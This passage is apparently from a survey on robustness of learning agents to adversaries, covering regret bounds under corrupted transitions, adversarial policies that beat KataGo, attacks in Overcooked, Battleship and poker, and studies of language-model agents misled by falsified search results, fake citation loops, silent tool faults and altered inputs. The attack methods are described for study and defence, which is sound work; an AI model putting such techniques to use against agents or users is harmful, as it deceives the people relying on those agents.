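A winning strategy has no regret under any of these definitions, but an agent with no regret may still lose often. Suppose the adversary on the four-place map tosses a coin before each episode and closes either the road from *a* to *g* or the road from *b* to *g*. The agent can't see which road is closed until it has left *s*. Every fixed policy reaches the goal about half the time, so an agent that fails in half its episodes has almost no regret against the best fixed policy.

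Even when the comparison policy always succeeds, a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes allows 100 failures, and they may all come at the beginning. That is acceptable for a program that recommends articles, but not for a robot that can't be repaired.

### When the adversary alters a limited number of episodes

In *corruption-robust reinforcement learning*, the agent learns by trial and error while an adversary alters rewards or transition probabilities by a total of up to *C* across all episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model with *C* as the number of corrupted episodes. Before each episode, the adversary sees the agent's policy and everything the agent has observed, and may replace the environment with any other. The agent doesn't know *C* or which episodes the adversary corrupted.

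Many standard algorithms choose the action that could plausibly turn out best. An adversary can defeat them with little interference by making a good action fail the first 50 times the agent tries it. The agent then concludes that the action is bad and rarely tries it again, so it never collects enough data to correct the mistake.

If the agent knows *C*, it can allow for this. After *m* tries of an action, the random error in its estimated success rate is of order 1/√*m*, and *C* corrupted tries can shift the estimate by at most *C*/*m*. With 10,000 tries and 50 corruptions, these are 1 and 0.5 percentage points. The agent should keep considering the action as long as a combined error of that size could make it the best. Adding up the possible errors over *T* tries gives about

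2√*T* + *C* ln *T*,

which is of order √*T* + *C* if one ignores constants and logarithms. Some loss in proportion to *C* is unavoidable when the comparison is with the best policy for each episode. In a corrupted episode, the adversary can withhold the reward from every action except the one the agent is least likely to take.

Lykouris and colleagues handle an unknown *C* by running about log *T* learners, each of which keeps a different fraction of the episodes as data. If the adversary corrupts 100 episodes, a learner that keeps each episode with probability 1/128 keeps fewer than one corrupted episode on average. Learners that keep less data can then rule out actions that the others wrongly favour. But they also learn slowly, and the resulting bound multiplies √*T* by *C*.

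*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed this multiplication, but its algorithm is computationally inefficient and its bound still contains *C*². *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieved a bound of √*T* + *C*, which matches a known lower bound, without knowing *C*. Its method alternates among several algorithms, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption. Any two that assume enough corruption should earn about the same reward, so if one earns clearly less than another that assumes more, its assumption must be too low.

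The table shows the three bounds for 10,000 episodes, keeping only their dependence on *T* and *C*. None of the algorithms requires *C* as an input.

| Source | Bound | *C* = 0 | *C* = 50 | *C* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + *C*)√*T* + *C*² | 100 | 7,600 | 60,100 |
| Chen and colleagues | √*T* + *C*² | 100 | 2,600 | 40,100 |
| Wei and colleagues | √*T* + *C* | 100 | 150 | 300 |

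An agent can't fail more than 10,000 times in 10,000 episodes, so the first two bounds are useless at *C* = 200.

The omitted factors matter in practice. One of the algorithms that Wei and colleagues build on has a bound of order √(*SAT*) + *S*²*A* + *SAC*, where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions, multiplied by logarithmic factors and factors that depend on *H*. With 50 states, four actions and *C* = 50, the three terms add up to about 21,400 for 10,000 episodes, which is more than the agent could lose. For 100 million episodes they add up to about 161,000, or 0.16 percent of the most it could lose.

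### Rewards are easier to protect than transitions

The adversary does much less harm if it can change only the rewards. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, let it choose the rewards arbitrarily in every episode and charge it only for changing the transitions. Their measure is

Cᴾ = min over P′ of Σₜ Σₕ max over (*s*, *a*) of ‖Pₜ(· | *s*, *a*) − P′(· | *s*, *a*)‖₁,

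where Pₜ contains the transition probabilities in episode *t*, P′ is a fixed model, and *h* runs over the steps of the episode. Lowering a move's chance of success from 90 to 60 percent in one episode adds 0.6 to this total, because the chances of success and failure each change by 0.3.

Their algorithm has regret of order √*T* + Cᴾ against the best fixed policy in the altered episodes. The first version needs Cᴾ as an input, but a second version removes this requirement. The adversary may know the algorithm, but it must choose all the rewards and transitions before the first episode. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to the agent's actions, as the adversary in Wei and colleagues' model can.

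If the best action is clearly better than the rest, the √*T* term can be replaced by U + √(U*C*ᴸ), where *C*ᴸ is the corruption of the rewards. U grows only with powers of log *T*, and it is larger when the best action's advantage is smaller. With U = 100 and *C*ᴸ = 400, the new term is 300, compared with √*T* = 10,000 for 100 million episodes. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues must be given Cᴾ to achieve this. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the same form, U + √(U*C*), for methods that adjust the policy directly.

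Other papers extend these results to environments with too many states to list. For one broad class, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives an algorithm whose dependence on *C* is nearly optimal. It also shows that if an agent learns only from recorded journeys, and the records cover the environment well enough, the harm from corruption is proportional to *C*/*T*, so doubling the number of records halves the harm from the same amount of corruption.

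The sharpest recent bound is for a simpler problem without transitions, in which the agent makes one choice per round and the reward depends on *d* features of that choice. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) proves a regret bound of order √(*dT* log *K*) + *dC*, where *K* is the number of possible choices. The adversary may see each choice before corrupting the reward, and the *dC* term matches the lower bound.

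### When the transitions may change in every episode

If the adversary can make a large change at even one step of every episode, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and a bound of √*T* + *C* no longer shows that the agent learns anything. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that any agent that sees only its own trajectories and rewards must sometimes have regret of order min{√(2ᴴ*T*), *T*} against the best fixed policy, however much computing power it has.

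Their proof uses a combination lock. Suppose an episode has 30 stages, and at each stage the agent presses one of two buttons. A secret sequence of 30 presses, the same in every episode, leads to the reward. At each stage the agent is in one of two rooms. It is in the first if every press so far has been correct, and a wrong press puts it in the second for the rest of the episode.

If the rooms never changed, the agent could learn the lock quickly, because it would have at most 120 combinations of stage, room and button to test and would test 30 of them in each episode. But the adversary tosses a coin for every stage of every episode to decide which of the two rooms is on the right track, so the agent can't tell from the room it sees whether its last press was correct. It learns only from the final reward, and a failure rules out just one of about 1.07 billion sequences. The policy of pressing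 the secret sequence succeeds every time, so the agent's regret keeps growing until it finds that sequence.

(In the full proof, the correct sequence only makes a good result slightly more likely, so the agent has to try each sequence many times.)

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that the exponential regret arises because the agent doesn't see the transition probabilities. If it learns all the transition probabilities and rewards after each episode, it can calculate how well every policy would have done and increase the weights of those that would have done well. The regret is then of order √(*H*³*ST* log *A*), with no exponential term.

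This method is impractical because the program needs a weight for every policy. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ policies. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and also showed that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard in general.

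Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, adapted an earlier argument to games. It starts from the problem of *learning parities with noise*, in which a learner must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example gives a string and a label for whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions, but some labels are wrong. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret set. In the corresponding game, the agent decides at each stage whether to count the current bit, and the state records whether its count so far is odd or even. A policy that does nearly as well as the best one would reveal the secret positions.

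### Competing with what the agent could guarantee

Tian and colleagues avoid the lock by choosing an easier comparison. They treat the environment as a game with fixed but unknown rules, in which both players' actions affect the next state and the agent never sees the adversary's actions. They compare the agent's reward with the *minimax value*, the expected reward it could guarantee if it knew the rules, rather than with the reward of the best policy in hindsight. Their algorithm is efficient, and its regret is of order *T*^(2/3), however many actions the adversary has.

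This comparison is the closest to the guarantees for known environments. If an agent that knew the rules would have a winning strategy, the minimax value is 1, and the learning agent fails at most about *T*^(2/3) times in *T* episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 failures in a million episodes, or 1 percent. The rules can include a budget for each episode if the state includes the amount left.

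In the lock, the minimax value is low because the adversary could make the agent fail no matter what the agent pressed. The algorithm can therefore match that value without finding the secret sequence, even though the adversary leaves the sequence usable in every episode. An agent that has learned to achieve the minimax value may still miss opportunities that a less hostile adversary leaves open.

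### Environments with a few vulnerable steps

Two papers from 2026 again measure regret against the best policy in hindsight. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that sublinear regret is possible even if the adversary changes every transition. The comparison policy may also depend on what happened earlier in the episode, which helps when the first few moves show what the adversary has changed in that episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the rate as √((*SA*)ᴴ*T*), ignoring logarithms, and Wang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The agent eventually learns, but it needs a number of episodes exponential in *H*.

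Schlisselberg and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that the adversary can change the transitions at only Λ particular steps of each episode, although it may change the rewards at every step. Their examples are a network with one vulnerable router and a robot that meets only a few obstacles. Because the transitions at all other steps stay the same, the learner can learn how likely a policy is to reach each later state, given each possible outcome of the vulnerable steps. The probabilities of those outcomes and the rewards may change from one episode to the next.

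When the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the comparison policies are memoryless, the part of the regret that grows exponentially with the number of vulnerable steps, Λ, is of order *H*√(*S*³*A*^(Λ+1)*T*). With two actions and one vulnerable step out of 50, the factor *A*^(Λ+1) is 4. If the adversary could change the transitions at every step, the corresponding factor would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

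The adversary may change the transitions at these steps by any amount in every episode without adding a term for *C* to the regret. But the algorithm must know which steps are vulnerable. Otherwise, the regret contains a term of order *T*^(2/3), which Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect is higher than necessary. Their algorithm for memoryless comparison policies is also computationally inefficient.

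### Learning which worst case to expect

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and each environment gives exact probabilities for what will happen. In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesian* approach, a hypothesis may instead contain a set of probability distributions, so the agent doesn't treat every change as a departure from one correct model. As in robust planning with a known model, the agent seeks the policy with the best worst case in that set, but it must also learn which hypothesis to trust.

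*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of regret for such agents. Each model assigns every decision a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set each time, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

For example, suppose an agent can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge works with a probability that Nature picks each day between 60 and 90 percent, and the tunnel always works with probability 70 percent. The best worst case is the tunnel's 70 percent. An agent that doesn't know these numbers can aim to do nearly as well:

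regret = *T* × (best worst-case reward under the true model) − agent's expected total reward

If Nature alternates the bridge's transition probability between 60 and 90 percent, the transitions differ from any fixed model by an average of 0.3 per day. Over 10,000 days, Cᴾ is 3,000, and a bound of √*T* + Cᴾ allows about 3,100 extra failures. In the infra-Bayesian model, these changes add nothing to the bound because they stay within the set.

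A *power-law* regret bound has the form

regret ≤ constant × *T*^α, with α < 1.

If α is 1/2, the average loss per day halves when the number of days quadruples. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds are not tight, but they determine which problems allow a bound of this form. The theory extends the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to learn which model is right. Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to linear bandits and to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, and improve the best known regret in both cases.

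The main assumption is that one of the agent's models contains Nature's actual behaviour. This is weaker than the usual requirement that some model give exactly the right probabilities. A model can be correct without explaining why the bridge fails more often on some days than on others.

A set wide enough to contain everything Nature might do will often have a worst case too poor to be worth guaranteeing. If the agent allows for the bridge and the tunnel both failing every day, it can guarantee nothing. But the agent can hold narrow hypotheses alongside wide ones, and if several are true, the regret bound applies to each of them. Suppose an agent considers both "the tunnel works at least half the time" and "the tunnel works at least 70 percent of the time." If the second is true, the agent will eventually do nearly as well as that hypothesis allows. The designer must still include a hypothesis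 that is both true and narrow enough to be useful, and a longer list of hypotheses may take longer to learn from. Appel and Kosoy also do not address how efficiently a program could compute the agent's decisions.

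## Do trained policies play as well as the guarantee requires?

A guarantee for a known environment applies to a strategy that a program has computed from a model. Many games have too many positions to compute such a strategy, so designers instead train a neural network by trial and error and hope that it comes close. But training rewards the network for beating the opponents it meets, which doesn't ensure that it can beat every opponent, as a winning strategy must.

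One way to test a trained policy is to freeze it and train a second program solely to beat it. If the second program fails, a better one might still succeed. The second program's success is evidence of a failure of training only if the policy made a mistake, since the agent may instead have been in a position from which no strategy could win.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go looks like a favourable case for training. It involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and the game must end because the rules forbid repeating a position. Therefore, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody can compute how because there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Go programs learn mainly by *self-play*, in which a program plays against itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

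*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how far this holds for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches.

The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. After training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by reaching positions where KataGo passed too early, then passing too, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules.

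Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. Against the unmodified program with ten million visits, the adversary still won 72 percent. It wins with a *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, the adversary surrounds the ring, and KataGo defends the ring too late.

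Both adversaries play Go so badly that amateurs beat them. KataGo therefore loses to them in games that an amateur's strategy can win. Human experts have also learned to copy the cyclic attack and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without help from a computer.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

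KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but further training produced adversaries that beat them with larger or differently shaped rings. One training run exposed an unrelated weakness, the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repetition then stops it from recapturing. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary that beat the retrained network.

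The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries but often lost to the last one. It also lost to a newly trained adversary that had never played the intermediate versions and had used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the network.

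| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

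The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none removed the weakness.

The third defence replaced the network. The cyclic attack works on at least five other strong Go programs, all of which use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, puts this program just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same blind spot may never learn that it matters.

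### Average strength and worst-case strength

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Even so, he said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms. Before the match, he had said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

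That is true of ordinary play. A month later, Ke Jie, a winner of eight major titles, claimed in a livestream that the best programs now lose to humans who play chaotically and pretend to be weak. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports him as saying that a human can win this way even after giving the program nine handicap stones. His claim agrees with the experiments but is much weaker evidence. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the version Shin played.

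KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. A single rating for each player can't represent this cycle. Ratings can predict how a program will do against opponents like those it has already played, but a guarantee depends on how it does against the opponent it does worst against.

A policy's *exploitability* measures this worst case. It is how much better the best possible opponent does, on average, against the policy than it would against perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would each average 0. An adversary that wins 95.7 percent of its games against the policy averages 0.914, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.914 out of a possible 1.

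*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found a similar difference in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The study trained only one such opponent per agent, so chance may account for some of the gap.

### Adding stones that change nothing

An earlier experiment let the adversary alter the board directly. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two meaningless stones. A stone counted as meaningless if a strong version of KataGo judged that it left the chances of winning almost unchanged. An attack on a game succeeded if, in at least one position from that game, the program chose a good move without the added stones but a losing move with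 them.

On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the attack succeeded every time against KataGo's network without search. With 50 steps of search per move, it succeeded in 68 percent of games. The abstract gives 58 percent, but in the detailed results that is how often the extra stones made KataGo misjudge who was winning. Three amateurs examined 100 attacks sampled from all the experiments and quickly agreed in 90 percent of cases that the extra stones were meaningless. KataGo therefore seems to have made mistakes in positions that it could still have won.

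Wang and colleagues objected that no opponent has this power in a real game. The added stones also make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a bad move, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't found a way to steer a game into such positions. The later adversaries used only legal moves to reach positions where KataGo blunders.

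### Three objects in a kitchen

A robot is more likely to find an object in an unexpected place than to face a trained opponent. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One policy controlled both cooks. The adversary could make up to three changes before play began. Each change put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The cooks could have produced any of these arrangements from the usual start.

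The adversary had full access to the policy's network. It estimated how much each possible change would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions, then combined the changes with the largest effects. It left out arrangements that often occurred in normal play, since the policy had adapted to those.

Wang and Liu also proposed a defence, *Boosted Adversarial Training*. A policy that scores almost nothing in a changed kitchen has no successes to learn from, so the method first trains it to act there roughly as it did in the usual kitchen. The method then continues reinforcement learning in a mix of usual and changed kitchens. The table shows average scores in four of the six kitchens for policies trained by self-play. The undefended policies received the same amount of extra training, but only in the usual kitchen.

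| Kitchen | Policy | No changes | Three random changes | Three chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Undefended | 342 | 88 | 37 |
| | Defended | 373 | 270 | 197 |
| Cross | Undefended | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| | Defended | 460 | 279 | 196 |
| Double Counters | Undefended | 305 | 30 | 9 |
| | Defended | 353 | 181 | 99 |
| Matrix | Undefended | 321 | 47 | 11 |
| | Defended | 336 | 209 | 108 |

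Across the six kitchens, the undefended policies kept between 1 and 12 percent of their normal score under attack, and the defended ones kept between 28 and 53 percent. A simpler method, training from a variety of starting arrangements, did about as well under attack in four kitchens but much worse in the other two.

The scores under random changes are the clearest evidence that training was at fault. These changes don't depend on the policy, so both policies faced the same kind of kitchen, yet in Cross the defended policy scored almost eight times as much as the other. Some loss may be unavoidable even for an optimal policy, but nobody has computed the best possible scores.

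Each score under attack is an average over ten arrangements that the adversary found using a rough estimate, so none of these figures is a worst case. Only a proved bound could rule out a much lower score in some other arrangement.

### When the training adversary is too weak

Training against an adversary helps only as far as the adversary finds the agent's weaknesses. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) examined this in Battleship. The adversary hides ships on a grid before play, and the agent fires at one square after another until it has sunk them all. The agent can win against any layout by firing at every square, so a good policy needs few shots.

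In the first experiment, the adversary followed fixed rules. Ahuja trained three groups of agents for the same number of steps and tested each on random layouts and on layouts with the ships spread far apart.

| Layouts in training | Shots on random layouts | Shots on spread-out layouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
| Fixed mixture of random and unusual | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
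| Alternating random and unusual | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |

Practice on unusual layouts made the agents much better at them and slightly worse at random ones. (The figure of 100.3 must be slightly wrong, because the average of the worst tenth of games in the same results is 100.) Simple scripted players still did much better than all the trained agents, so even the improved policies were far from the best possible.

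In the second experiment, the adversary learned too, taking turns training with the agent. Ahuja proves that a perfectly trained adversary would make the agent need at least as many shots as random layouts do, because the adversary could always place its ships at random. Yet in four of nine rounds, the trained adversary's layouts were easier than random ones. Doing well against such an adversary is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do against the worst layout.

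Ahuja then gave the adversary four times as much training in one run. In the first round of that run, its layouts went from 1.4 shots easier than random ones to 0.1 shots harder. This suggests that the adversary had needed more training, but a change of 1.5 shots in a single run is weak evidence. Ahuja's deliberately cautious bound on the sampling error is about 36 shots at 95 percent confidence for games of up to 100 shots.

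### Taking actions away

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) uses small poker games to test agents whose legal actions vanish, as when a motor breaks or an online service shuts down. A decision point is everything the agent knows when it must act, namely its own card, any public card and the bets so far. The adversary can attack a limited number of decision points, set by its budget. It removes one action, such as raising, at each point it attacks, but always leaves at least one. The adversary learns which actions to remove while the agent continues to train without them.

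Kujur measures damage by the agent's average winnings per hand and compares the learned adversary with random removal. The table gives the results for versions of Leduc poker with different numbers of cards.

| Cards | Agent's decision points | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
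| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur concludes that the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the game, but nearly all of the growth is between the two smallest games. The last column gives ratios of the scores, not of the losses that removal caused. The ratios of the losses are 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, which do not increase steadily. In the six-card game, Kujur also made random removal affect exactly as many decision points as the learned adversary did, about 65 on average, and the ratio was again 2.2. The larger games have no such matched comparison, so part of the factor of 4.8 may come from the number of decision points affected.

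The learned adversary didn't always do more harm than random removal. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, the agent has six decision points with two actions each. With a budget of one, learned removal cut the agent's average to −0.21, compared with −0.02 for random removal. With a budget of four, the average was −0.41 under random removal and −0.28 under learned removal, so the learned adversary must have missed a better attack.

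With a budget of six, the agent in Kuhn poker has only one action left at every decision point. It lost 0.98 per hand, but no amount of training could have helped, because it had no choices to make. To separate this kind of harm from a failure of training, let v₀ be the best average that the agent could guarantee in the original game, v₁ the best it could guarantee after the perturbation, and *s* what its policy guarantees after the perturbation. Then

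v₀ − *s* = (v₀ − v₁) + (v₁ − *s*).

The first bracket is harm that no policy could avoid, and the second is harm caused by this policy's own failure. In Kuhn poker with a budget of six, the second bracket is zero.

In six-card Leduc poker, the size of each bracket is unknown. A normally trained agent averaged −0.58 when the adversary's removals first took effect. After further training without the removed actions, it averaged −2.65, and an agent trained from scratch without them averaged −2.71. Kujur interprets these results as a failure to adapt, but the opponent was also learning and may have learned to exploit an agent with fewer options. If v₁ is about −2.7, the agents had learned to play the reduced game well, and their losses were unavoidable.

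Kujur also tested a chase game on a five-by-five grid, where the agent tries to reach a goal before a predator catches it. The agent's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 under random removal and to −0.58 under learned removal. Always removing the upward move made no difference, because the agent found other routes. The agent met only 149 different positions, and both players see the whole grid, so the attractor computation could show which of those positions the agent could still have won from.

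## Do language-model agents meet the assumptions about observation and goals?

The Go and poker programs could lose, but they always received a true description of the game, their opponents had a known list of moves, and the rules defined a win. A *language-model agent* may have none of these advantages. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly reads text, chooses an action, such as using a *tool* to search the web or edit a file, and reads the result. It gets information about the world only through its tools and the user's messages.

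### False tool outputs

In the formal games with limited sight, the agent may not know which places the adversary has disabled, but it can trust whatever it inspects. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent can trust what it inspects. In *adversarial environmental injection*, the adversary changes what the tools return before the agent reads it. The adversary gives the agent no instructions and can't see or alter the model or its prompt.

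The experiments tested two kinds of attack. In the first, the agent judged whether a claim was true from ten search results, and the adversary falsified one, three or five of them. The *drift rate* is the share of the agent's verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where it declined to give one. In the second, the agent reviewed scientific literature by following citations, and the adversary added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. The *entry rate* is the share of runs in which the agent opened a fake paper.

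Most of the 11,000 runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. Without interference, these models misjudged 7.9 percent of claims. Zhan and colleagues then repeated part of the study on five newer models.

| Model | Drift rate, five of ten results false | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
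| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Average of newer models | 42.5% | 72.7% |
| Average of older models | 58.4% | 59.3% |

The newer models resisted false search results better. The paper describes the rate at which agents entered a loop as essentially unchanged, which is true only without Llama 3. Leaving it out is reasonable because an agent can have a low entry rate by doing too little to encounter a loop. Llama 3 opened a paper and followed its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered a loop in seven of those.

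Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false text and avoiding loops are independent abilities. A statistical model trained to predict the success of one kind of attack did little better than chance on the other. But each language model's average results suggest that the two abilities overlap more than this. Among the older models that used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst. In the newer group, the two models with the lowest drift rates also had the lowest entry rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still entered loops in 58 percent of runs, so a good result on one test doesn't ensure a good result on the other.

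Some of the wrong verdicts may have been unavoidable. If the adversary can make the tools return the same text whether a claim is true or false, no policy can judge correctly in both cases, so a careful agent can only decline to answer. But when the fake papers were crude, with invented journals and obvious anomalies, the older models still opened them in 26 percent of runs, which a better policy could have avoided.

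Making agents more suspicious makes them complete fewer ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested two defences, filtering out unusual text and telling the agent to scrutinise tool outputs. Each stopped all the citation loops, but false search results still succeeded 14 to 22 percent of the time. When there was no attack, the defences lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 83 percent to between 48 and 58 percent.

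### Announced and silent faults

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, stay closer to the formal models. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made tools fail at points fixed in advance. At most one tool fails in each group of interchangeable tools. They listed every valid sequence of tool calls beforehand, so they know whether another route exists. If none does, the correct response is to stop.

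A fault may be temporary, like a failed action that the agent can retry, or permanent. It may also produce an error message or be silent. A silent fault returns output in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. The table shows how often nine models recovered, on average, when their prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
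|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The warning made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when nothing failed. With announced, temporary faults, it completed 75.5 percent with the warning in its prompt and 49 percent without it. With silent, temporary faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 7 to 43 percent. These agents could often recover from faults once warned, whereas a winning strategy allows for faults from the start.

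Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary success but only 4.9 points in recovery.

### One altered input

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They altered one input per run: the user's request, the task instructions, the notes from an earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. A language model wrote each alteration, which removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. A second language model checked that the goal was unchanged and that the agent could still reach it, if necessary by asking the user for missing information.

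The agents attempted 25 professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 25 tasks that required several software applications. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the models and for all ten together. The professional tasks allow partial credit.

| Model | Professional, original | Professional, altered | Software, original | Software, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
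| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Some models' scores fell only a little, but the model that scored best on the original professional tasks had the largest drop. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AgentNoiseBench, an earlier test in which noisy requests and tool outputs lowered the performance of a wide range of models.

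In one of the professional tasks, the agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain from an acquisition. The target earned 466 million dollars, the buyer paid 4.5 times those earnings, and the market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its own earnings. The answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The alteration removed the 17.1 from the agent's notes, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent multiplied the other two numbers and reported 2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

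Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the original task. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. Each agent attempted each version of a task only once, so some of these failures may have been bad luck. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often an agent noticed a problem and recovered.

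An agent's average score over 12 alterations can be much higher than its worst-case score. An agent that solved every task under 11 of them and none under the twelfth would average 92 percent, but an adversary who could choose the alteration would defeat it every time.

### A game whose rules change

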